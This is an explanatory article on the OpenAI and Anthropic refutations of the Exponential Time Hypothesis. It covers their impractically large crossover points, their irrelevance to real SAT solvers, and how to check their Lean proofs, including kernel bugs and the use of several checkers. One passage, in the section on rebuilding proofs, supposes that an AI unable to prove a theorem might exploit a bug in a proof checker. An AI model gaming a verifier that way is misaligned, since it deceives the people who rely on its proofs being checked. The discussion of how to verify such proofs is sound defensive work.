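| Deciding, randomized | $1.307^n$ | 0.387 | $n = 2^{557}$ |

Even with a constant of 1, the algorithm would beat the best methods for deciding 3-SAT only on formulas with far more variables than the observable universe has atoms (roughly $10^{80}$, or $2^{266}$).

These figures are very sensitive to the constant. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, and with those and a constant of 1, the bound is below $2^n$ at practically every size. Dias and Lima therefore treat the constant as an unknown $C$ and calculate where each of the theorem's two bounds falls below $2^n$:

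| $C$ | All k-CNF formulas | At most $Dn$ clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10^{32}$ | 55 |
| 3 | $10^{126}$ | 8,100 |
| 10 | $10^{3517}$ | $10^{43}$ |
| 50 | $10^{181{,}956}$ | $10^{1086}$ |

The last column follows from the fact that the exponent $Cn/\sqrt{\ln n}$ is below $n$ exactly when $\ln n > C^2$. Doubling $C$ therefore quadruples the number of digits in the crossover point. A factor of 2 that would hardly matter in an ordinary running time can decide here whether an input with that many variables fits on a disk.

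### Where the algorithm stops being exhaustive search

OpenAI's paper doesn't give a value for $C$, but it does specify the parameters of its algorithms and the tests that determine when they use the new method. If the tests fail, the algorithms use exhaustive search. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider published a note that calculates the input sizes below which the tests always fail. The algorithm in the main text uses exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables, and the one in Appendix D does so on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

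The second number comes from a single test. In Appendix D, the number of classes of interpolation positions is

$$u = \left\lfloor \frac{\lceil \log_2 s\rceil}{2^{17}} \right\rfloor, \qquad s = n+m.$$

The method needs at least one class, so $\lceil\log_2 s\rceil$ must be at least $2^{17} = 131{,}072$. At $s = 2^{131071}$, the rounded logarithm is 131,071 and $u$ is 0. One more clause raises the rounded logarithm to 131,072 and $u$ to 1. An ordinary floating-point logarithm would give the same value for both inputs. Szeider's short Python script avoids this problem by reproducing both thresholds in exact integer arithmetic.

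Majdoddin traces the threshold for the main text's algorithm to the tests in equation (2.19) of OpenAI's paper and gives it more precisely as $2^{1.09\cdot10^{10}}$ variables. A test may fail up to such large inputs because OpenAI's design splits the formula into only about $\sqrt{\log n}/(\log\log n)^2$ groups. Taken literally, with logarithms to base 2, this number is less than 1 until $n = 2^{65536}$ and reaches 2, the fewest groups that would split the formula at all, only at about $n = 2^{520{,}000}$. The constants in the actual tests push the threshold much higher.

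Both numbers depend on one choice of parameters. The fraction $2^{-17}$ in Appendix D is a convenient value for the proof, and a larger fraction that still satisfied the proof's conditions would lower the threshold. OpenAI had little reason to look for one, since any constant suffices to refute ETH.

### Where the proved bound falls below $2^n$

When the algorithm in Appendix D stops being exhaustive search, it is not yet faster. Dias and Lima follow the constants through its proof to find where the bound starts to help. The previous analysis of the network gave an exponent of $2\pi\sqrt{24}\,M/\sqrt u$ in natural units, where $M$ is the number of edges. Since $u$ is at most $\lceil\log_2 s\rceil/2^{17}$, the exponent in base 2 is at least

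$$\frac{K_0M}{\sqrt{\lceil\log_2 s\rceil}}, \qquad K_0 = \frac{2\pi\sqrt{24\cdot2^{17}}}{\ln 2} \approx 16{,}077.$$

The network has at least two edges for every variable that occurs in the formula. If every variable occurs, the exponent is at least $32{,}154\,n/\sqrt{\lceil\log_2 s\rceil}$, which is below $n$ only if $\log_2 s$ exceeds about $1.03\times10^9$. At Szeider's threshold the square root is only 362, so the proved bound is no better than about $2^{89n}$. Exhaustive search is the better choice until the bound falls below $2^n$.

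Typical hard formulas need more edges. Random 3-CNF formulas change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable at about 4.26 clauses per variable, and benchmark collections often use this ratio. At this ratio, if every variable occurs at least three times, the network has about 45 edges per variable. The bound is then at least $2^n$ until $\log_2 n$ exceeds $5.3\times10^{11}$. In the terms of the last table, $C$ is about 600,000.

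A number with a billion binary digits takes up about 125 megabytes, so a laptop can store $n$, but nobody could write down a formula with $n$ variables.

The calculation covers formulas with at most about $n\log\log n$ clauses. For formulas with more clauses, OpenAI's algorithm uses parity checks, whose running time depends on another constant that the paper doesn't state, so Dias and Lima give no figure.

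One condition in the proof, that $u$ be at least $(\log_2 s)^{4/5}$ up to rounding, would raise the threshold far beyond even these numbers. With the fraction $2^{-17}$, the condition holds for the whole network only when $\log_2 s$ is at least $2^{85}$, or about $4\times10^{25}$. Majdoddin reports that Tulsyan, who published a separate note on the constants, reads the condition as a hypothesis of the proof. Majdoddin sets it aside, arguing that it is needed only to make $2^u$ larger than certain fixed powers of $\log_2 s$, and that a $u$ of a few hundred is enough for this.

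On that reading, Majdoddin estimates the crossover point of Appendix D against the best earlier counting algorithms rather than exhaustive search. With one clause per variable, it is about $2^{4.4\cdot10^{10}}$. Improvements that seem justified but remain unproved would lower it to about $2^{370{,}000}$. Reducing the constants by a factor of more than a hundred can therefore still leave the crossover point far too large for practical use.

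### Anthropic's crossover points

Anthropic's algorithm does better on sparse formulas. In its recursion, the exponent is $e$ times the number of shared bits, counting each bit at both ends. For a 3-CNF formula this number is less than $6m$, so with one clause per variable the algorithm beats exhaustive search once $e$ is below $\tfrac16$. That first happens at level 4, where $e = 0.159$ and the network has $2^{894}$ nodes. The algorithm can use a level only if $m$ is at least the ninth power of its number of nodes, which gives

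$$m \ge 2^{9\cdot894} = 2^{8046}.$$

Anthropic's paper itself remarks that the bound beats exhaustive search only when $\log m$ is above 8,000.

Majdoddin compares the algorithm with the best earlier counting methods instead. With one clause per variable, the best earlier method takes about $1.4423^m$ steps, so $e$ has to be below 0.088. Reducing $e$ that far takes two more levels and raises the crossover point to $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin then improves the recursion step by step and proves that each change is valid. The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the crossover point in clauses. Each row includes the changes above it.

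| Change | One clause per variable | 4.26 clauses per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm as Anthropic wrote it | 33,858 | 552,042 |
| Smallest groups that the proof allows | 28,761 | 246,356 |
| Smaller starting network | 22,264 | 197,966 |
| Fast matrix multiplication at the lowest level | 5,396 | 51,204 |
| Exact count of shared bits | 1,538 | 47,986 |
| Better grouping of the clauses at the top level | 417 | 10,766 |

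Small savings have large effects because each level roughly doubles the number of bits needed to count the nodes. For example, a variable with $d$ occurrences needs only $d-1$ equality tests, so the exact number of shared bits is $2(3m-n)$ rather than $6m$. With one clause per variable, this is $4m$, and $e$ can be as high as 0.132 instead of 0.088. That saves two levels and cuts the logarithm from 5,396 to 1,538.

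Even the smallest proved value, $2^{417}$, is about $10^{125}$ clauses. Majdoddin calculates it using only the *main term* of the running time, the part that grows fastest. The omitted terms are positive, so including them can only raise the crossover point.

For 3-CNF formulas with any number of clauses, the numbers are much worse. The parity checks raise the total to about 2,500 bits per variable, again counted at both ends, while the best deterministic method for deciding 3-SAT has an exponent of only $0.409n$. So $e$ has to fall to about 0.00016, which takes 25 levels. At level $\ell$ the network has roughly $2^{60\cdot2^\ell}$ nodes, and this version needs $n$ to be at least the seventeenth power of that number. The crossover point is therefore about

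$$2^{17\cdot60\cdot2^{25}} \approx 2^{3.4\cdot10^{10}}$$

variables. Fast matrix multiplication at the lowest level saves two levels and brings the estimate down to $2^{8.6\cdot10^9}$. With the cruder inequalities in Anthropic's own proof, it would be $2^{2.2\cdot10^{12}}$.

According to Majdoddin, Szeider independently evaluated Anthropic's recursion and found that, with five clauses per variable, it beats exhaustive search on formulas with at least $2^{275616}$ clauses. Majdoddin's model gives the same number.

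The version that counts how many assignments satisfy each possible number of clauses is compared with a different algorithm, one for Max-SAT that takes about $1.2886^m$ steps. With one clause per variable, Majdoddin lowers the point at which this version becomes faster from $2^{68364}$ to about $2^{1016}$ clauses.

### What better constants could not change

Majdoddin shows that the method itself is part of the reason Anthropic's recursion isn't useful at ordinary sizes, so a cleverer version that rewrites rectangles the same way wouldn't be either. With this way of rewriting, the first level of the recursion reduces $e$ only if the next network has more than $2^{28}$ nodes. Even with the improved grouping, the number of clauses must be at least the square of the number of nodes, so the recursion doesn't help with any problem that has fewer than $2^{56}$ clauses.

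A more general limit applies to *grid algorithms*, which rewrite and merge on a grid as Anthropic's algorithm does, but with any exact identity on the rectangles. For a network with $K$ nodes, Majdoddin's lower bound on their $e$ is $1/(2\log_2K)$, up to negligible corrections. For general 3-SAT, $e$ has to be below about 0.00016, so

$$\log_2 K > \frac{1}{2\times0.00016} \approx 3{,}100.$$

The number of variables has to be at least $K^2$, which puts the crossover point at $2^{6200}$ or higher. Majdoddin rounds this to $2^{6000}$.

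The limit on $e$ is a theorem, but the figure of $2^{6000}$ holds only in a simplified model. The model drops all lower-order terms and assumes that 3-SAT is passed to the network through Anthropic's reduction, which uses an estimated 2,500 bits per variable. A reduction that used fewer bits would lower the figure.

A method whose $e$ falls like a power of $K$ instead of a power of $\log K$ would lower the crossover point the most. If $e$ fell like $K^{-0.1}$, the crossover point in the model would be no more than about $2^{234}$ variables, and a faster fall would lower it further. Majdoddin argues that this requires rewriting patterns that connect three or more merged groups at once. No known construction does this, and finding one might not be enough.

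The $2^{6000}$ limit doesn't apply to the algorithm in OpenAI's Appendix D because it is not a grid algorithm. Halving the permitted exponent roughly quadruples the logarithm of its crossover point, as it does for Anthropic's current recursion, but OpenAI's crossover points are higher because its constant is so large.

None of these results limits all algorithms. Szeider's thresholds would change if OpenAI picked other parameters. Dias and Lima's would change with a better analysis or a better version of the same method, and Majdoddin's limit applies to one family of methods. Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT on a thousand variables can't exist. The Satisfiability Hypothesis, as Molter states it in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, covers every deterministic algorithm, but it is a conjecture. It also allows any constant factor in the running time, so even if it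 is true, it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm at any particular input size.

### SAT solvers in use

The refutation does not affect the programs that solve satisfiability problems today. Szeider points out that OpenAI's algorithm is exhaustive search on every input that fits in any computer's memory, and existing solvers are already far better than exhaustive search.

Dias and Lima counted the satisfying assignments of 100 benchmark formulas, each with 20 variables and 91 clauses, by exhaustive search and by eliminating variables one at a time, a standard method that uses the formula's structure. The two methods agreed every time. Exhaustive search took 0.78 seconds on average and elimination took 0.004 seconds. At 50 variables, exhaustive search has to check $2^{50}$ assignments, and even elimination needs tables with at least $2^{34}$ entries. Counters such as sharpSAT and d4 routinely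 handle formulas of this size.

Solvers that only decide satisfiability can handle much larger formulas of the right kind. *SAT, MaxSAT, and SMT for …* (2026) calls their success on highly structured industrial problems, such as verification, remarkable. The paper itself studies less familiar formulas, which come from finding the distance of a quantum error-correcting code and contain many parity constraints. Solver performance on these has received little systematic study. In both cases, performance depends on the structure of the formulas.

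People also used the lower bounds derived from ETH informally, as a warning against looking for a dramatically faster exact algorithm. The bounds no longer stand as proofs, but the practical advice is hardly weaker than before, because neither refutation gives an algorithm that is faster at any input size someone could run.

Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, sees a broader failure here, in which applied mathematicians build a model to solve a problem, become absorbed in the puzzles it creates and forget the original problem. Recht thinks there is probably no better example than complexity theory. When Jack Edmonds needed a word for a fast matching algorithm in 1965, he began with the dictionary meaning of "efficient", "adequate in operation or performance". OpenAI's algorithm is not efficient in that sense, though it didn't have to be to refute ETH.

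## How to check the result: the Lean theorem and the other proofs

Running OpenAI's algorithm can't show that it is subexponential, because it does exhaustive search on every input that fits in a computer. Only a proof can show that, and the proof of the interpolation algorithm alone is about sixty pages long, as Dias and Lima describe it. With OpenAI's Lean version, a reader has to understand only the theorem's statement and the definitions it depends on, and a computer can check the rest.

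### The formal theorem

Lean has a small core program, the *kernel*, which accepts a theorem only if the proof establishes exactly the statement in the file. The kernel can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) compares Lean to a calculator, which gets the arithmetic right even if you typed in the wrong sum.

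Popular AI (2026), in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*, summarizes OpenAI's note on what the Lean proof covers. The theorem concerns exact counting for k-CNF formulas, for any fixed $k$, in a canonical encoding, which is one standard way to write each formula as a string of symbols. In ordinary notation, the intended result is as follows. For every $k$ there are a machine $M$ and constants $a$ and $C$ such that, for every k-CNF formula $F$ with $n$ variables and an encoding of length $L \ge 2$, $M$ outputs $\#F$ after at most

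$$L^a\cdot 2^{Cn(\ln\ln n)^2/\sqrt{\ln n}}$$

steps. The Lean theorem also keeps the machine's memory below a fixed power of $L$, although a refutation of ETH doesn't need this.

A small change to such a statement can make it provable without any progress on 3-SAT. Each row of the table gives a possible flaw and something that would satisfy the flawed version.

| Flaw in the statement | What would satisfy it |
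|---|---|
| $M$ may depend on $F$ | A machine that prints the right number without reading the formula |
| $M$ may depend on $n$ | A machine with a built-in table of answers for all formulas on $n$ variables |
| $C$ may depend on $n$ | Exhaustive search, with $C$ chosen to make the exponent equal to $n$ |
| The encoding may be $2^n$ symbols long | Exhaustive search, which is then polynomial in $L$ |
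| The encoding may contain the count | A machine that copies the count from its input |

A reader has to check that the theorem statement introduces the machine and the constants before the formula, and that the encoding lists only the clauses. Such an encoding is short. With 1,000 variables, a literal takes 11 bits, ten for the variable and one for the negation, so a 3-CNF formula with 4,260 clauses takes about 18 kilobytes.

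When $n = 1$, the exponent divides by $\sqrt{\ln 1} = 0$. Lean's mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so the exponential factor would be 1. This is harmless because counting the satisfying assignments of a formula with one variable takes polynomial time.

The last step is to compare the Lean theorem with ETH. In *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Molter states ETH with a polynomial factor in $L$, as in the theorem, so only the exponents remain to compare.

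Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean statement the day after the announcement and found that it correctly states the intended result, with a bound that is weaker than the paper's but still subexponential. Szeider did not assess whether the proof is correct, but Lean's kernel checks the Lean version of the proof.

Anthropic keeps the statement of its own Lean theorem in a short file so that readers can check it. According to Novaknown, Anthropic warns that the match between this file and the paper is not machine-checked. AI models compared the two, and when Anthropic wrote the paper, it knew of no person who had checked the file.

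Novaknown considers it a weakness of both results that no human has compared them with the papers. The comparison matters for citing a theorem exactly as it appears in one of the papers, but not for knowing whether ETH is false. If a formal theorem correctly defines 3-SAT, running time and a subexponential bound, it refutes ETH whatever the paper contains.

### Why the weaker exponent is enough

The exponent in OpenAI's Lean theorem has $(\ln\ln n)^2$ where the paper's main theorem has $\ln\ln n$. The Lean exponent is that of the interpolation algorithm, and OpenAI does not claim in its note on the Lean proof that the proof covers the better bound from Appendix D.

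The argument that worked for the main theorem works here too. Applying $\ln y < y$ to $y = (\ln n)^{1/8}$ gives $\ln\ln n < 8(\ln n)^{1/8}$, so

$$\frac{C(\ln\ln n)^2}{\sqrt{\ln n}} < \frac{64\,C(\ln n)^{1/4}}{(\ln n)^{1/2}} = \frac{64\,C}{(\ln n)^{1/4}}.$$

The right side falls below any $c > 0$ once $\ln n$ exceeds $(64C/c)^4$, and the polynomial factor is again negligible, so ETH is false.

Trying a few ordinary values of $n$ gives the opposite impression. With $C = 1$, the two exponents are these percentages of $n$:

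| $n$ | Paper's main theorem | Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | 74% | 142% |
| $10^6$ | 71% | 185% |
| $10^{24}$ | 54% | 217% |
| $10^{100}$ | 36% | 195% |
| $10^{10{,}000}$ | 6.6% | 66% |
| $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$ | 1.0% | 14% |

The percentage for the Lean theorem rises until $n$ is about $5\times10^{23}$ and then starts to fall, so someone who calculated it only up to a billion variables could easily conclude that the bound was getting worse. The two columns differ by a factor of $\ln\ln n$, which is still below 15 in the last row.

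### The machine that does the counting

Novaknown reports that both Lean proofs measure time on a *Turing machine*, while the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. A Turing machine is a theoretical machine that stores its data on a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each. In one step it reads the cell under its head, writes a symbol there and moves the head to a neighbouring cell. An ordinary computer can jump directly to any place in its memory, and the standard model of such a computer is the *random-access machine*, or RAM.

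The Turing machine is the safer model for a refutation of ETH because a RAM can store the tape as an array and simulate each step with a few operations. An algorithm that is subexponential on a Turing machine is therefore also subexponential on an ordinary computer.

A RAM can also be defined too generously, for example by letting it multiply numbers of any length in a single step. Starting from 2, such a machine can square $n$ times and reach $2^{2^n}$, which has more than $2^n$ binary digits, in $n$ steps. If it can also divide such numbers in one step, it can do exponentially much work in each operation and solve 3-SAT in polynomially many steps. A subexponential bound on that machine would not carry over to real computers. A Turing machine can't do this because it needs at least one step for every digit it writes.

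An algorithm takes longer on a Turing machine than on a RAM because the head has to travel along the tape to find each piece of data. OpenAI's algorithm uses only polynomial space, so the distance the head travels each time is at most polynomial. Suppose a formula has 10,000 variables and the algorithm needs $10^8$ bits of memory. If every RAM step takes $10^8$ steps on the tape, the exponent of the running time, written as a power of 2, grows by about 27, or 0.27% of $n$. This percentage tends to zero as $n$ grows.

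Even without the bound on memory, the difference between a RAM and a Turing machine would not affect the refutation of ETH. A RAM that runs for $T$ steps can use at most $T$ memory cells, so a Turing machine can simulate it in roughly $T^2$ steps. Squaring the running time only doubles the exponent, so a subexponential running time stays subexponential. The choice of machine matters more for algorithms that only lower the base, since squaring $1.307^n$ gives about $1.708^n$.

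Carlos Toledo, who replicates Lean proofs independently of OpenAI and Anthropic, pointed out on the day of the announcement that the step from one machine to the other relied on an informal textbook argument. On 6 November he reported checks that close this gap for both companies' proofs, and a running-time bound for the ordinary computer model that Lean has also checked.

Novaknown lists what Toledo's own records leave open. Some steps of the bridge between the two models are written in prose rather than Lean. Claude agents wrote the bridge, and another AI agent approved the library work. The checks apply to modified copies of OpenAI's and Anthropic's files, so a careful reader should compare the copies with the originals, for example with a standard file-comparison program. None of this affects the original theorems about Turing machines. A mistake in the bridge would leave a gap in the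 formal account of ordinary computers, but the textbook argument would still apply to them.

### Rebuilding the proof

We rebuild a Lean proof by downloading its files and the version of Lean the project specifies, then having the kernel check everything again. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, recommends further tests if an AI wrote the code. Its example is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of which came with Lean code. By mid-November nobody had tested them systematically.

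A file can compile without proving its theorem. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and gives only a warning. An author can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from it. The command `#print axioms` reveals both problems by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. For a complete proof, the list should normally contain nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The command does not catch a misleading definition, such as a wrong definition of "satisfying assignment", which is another reason to read the definitions.

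The kernel can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry`, and the kernel accepted it because a check was missing in how it handled certain nested definitions. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour of Gopinathan's report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

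The usual protection is to run a proof through a second checker written by someone else. At first, this also failed for Kumar's Collatz file, which passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, because of a different bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. De Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work but users need current versions of both Lean and the checker.

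This matters for the ETH proofs because a project can specify an old version of Lean, and rebuilding it with that version repeats any mistake the old kernel made. Exporting the proof and running it through up-to-date checkers avoids this. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recommends using several checkers, in the hope that a bug in one will be absent from the others, and mentions a public collection of 36. Breitner also wrote con-leche, a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness. The Lean community used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

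AI models are now good at finding bugs in proof checkers, so an AI that could not prove a theorem might exploit a bug instead. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions. The same invalid proof would have to pass every checker a reader uses, which becomes less likely with each added checker.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams opened an examination of the refutation that includes a web page for Lean replications. The page has Toledo's checks and a report by Totó Busnello, who read both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Szeider also read OpenAI's statement, so at least two people have examined it. Busnello is the only person Novaknown names as having examined Anthropic's.

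Toledo notes that the match between Lean's definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". The same is true of every formal proof, because textbook definitions are in ordinary language and Lean can't compare them with its own. For ETH, the reader has to check only a few definitions (literals, clauses, satisfying assignments, the machine and its running time) and doesn't need to understand the ideas about blends or eigenvalues.

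### Anthropic's proof as a second check

Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reaches the same exponent as OpenAI's main theorem, $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, by a different method. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens (roughly ten million words) and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

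Both proofs start by sparsifying general formulas, and both use parity checks to handle formulas with many clauses per variable. Anthropic's proof counts with clique sums instead of using the blends, the design and the interpolation. Its bound in terms of the number of clauses needs no sparsification.

Anthropic's paper is useful evidence for a reader who doesn't trust Lean, because a fatal mistake in OpenAI's design of groups and summaries would not affect Anthropic's clique sums. An error in the sparsification lemma could undermine both results for general formulas, but that lemma dates from 2001 and many researchers have used it since. Its counting version was published well over a decade ago.

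Anthropic's Lean proof also covers its main theorem with the better exponent, whereas OpenAI's covers the weaker one. Anthropic's is therefore the better starting point for anyone who wants a formal proof that 3-SAT can be solved in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$. Either proof is enough to refute ETH. Having two Lean proofs gives some protection against a badly chosen definition in one of them, but much less against a bug in Lean's kernel, which could cause Lean to accept errors in both.

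People appear to have worked through parts of Anthropic's argument in detail. Majdoddin and Tulsyan separately calculated how large a formula with one clause per variable has to be before the recursion helps. Tulsyan compared it with exhaustive search, using the lemmas in the Lean files, and Majdoddin compared it with the best earlier counting algorithms. Both arrived at $2^{33858}$ clauses. Majdoddin treats the agreement as an independent check of the calculation. The agreement makes an arithmetic slip in the recursion less likely, though it doesn't check the identities the recursion is based on.

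Human understanding of the whole proof is more limited. The paper's page on the preprint site Hexagon has the labels "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

### Proofs for human readers

For readers who want to follow an argument themselves, Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's exposition on Computational Complexity. Like Kintali's, it proves a weaker bound than the best one to keep the argument simple, which is a sensible choice for checking the ETH result.

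Kintali's proof keeps the four main steps of OpenAI's argument: sparsification, bounded occurrences, spectral replacement and rational interpolation. Its bound, which Cook quotes from the abstract, is

$$C_\varepsilon\,(n+m+1)^{c_\varepsilon}\,2^{\varepsilon n}$$

bit operations for every fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Counting operations on single bits avoids the problem with RAMs that multiply enormous numbers in one step.

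Both $C_\varepsilon$ and $c_\varepsilon$ are constants for a fixed $\varepsilon$, though they may grow without limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Suppose that $c_\varepsilon = 1{,}000$ for some $\varepsilon$. On a 3-CNF formula with ten million variables and no repeated clauses, the polynomial factor adds at most about 71,000 to the exponent, or 0.7% of $n$. With a billion variables, it adds less than 0.01% of $n$.

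Readers of OpenAI's paper who care only about ETH can also keep $\varepsilon$ fixed. They can then skip the parity checks and all of Appendix D, which only improve the bound.

Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published a more independent proof in November, in an 18-page report titled *Counting from geographic information retrieval*. They describe their refutation as self-contained and elementary, which means that it uses only basic tools, though such a proof can still be hard to follow. In a statement quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they say they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, explore possible constructions and turn sketches into proofs, but they attribute the main ideas to themselves.

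This makes the report a different kind of paper from the two October papers, in which AI models supplied the central ideas and people had to work out afterwards why they were right. Two researchers can now answer questions about a refutation of ETH from their own understanding of it. The report is also less than a third as long as OpenAI's sixty-page paper, so checking it from beginning to end is more realistic.

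### The examination by Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams

The version that OpenAI announced was already a rewrite, because Impagliazzo had found the first one unreadable.

Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams described their role in the work in an open letter, *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* (TCS is theoretical computer science). They explained that OpenAI had told them of a claimed refutation and that their names might appear in connection with its release, and they invited colleagues to take part. When they opened the public examination, they added, "Our involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim."

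An earlier case shows why experts wait. In 2015 László Babai announced a much faster algorithm for graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from the names of their nodes. Specialists studied the proof for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis of the running time. Babai repaired it within days.

Unlike Babai's proof, the ETH proofs come with Lean theorems that include the number of steps on a Turing machine, so the kernel has checked the running-time analysis as well as the correctness of the count. The printed version of OpenAI's paper could still contain an error, especially in the parts that give the sharper bound, but that would not invalidate the Lean theorem.

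Most importantly, the examination can explain why the method works and how far it extends, which Lean can't do. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Researchers who want to repair those papers or adapt the new algorithms to other problems need to understand the ideas as well as know that the theorem is true.

Many people have accepted the result without waiting for the examiners. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was "safe to assume" ETH was "toast". Brunner and colleagues started from the refutation and considered the hypotheses that could replace ETH.

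By 28 November, according to Novaknown, the three examiners had issued no report and set no date for one. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of 2026 and were asking other researchers what form it should take. Anthropic had not appointed any outside reviewers for its own proof.
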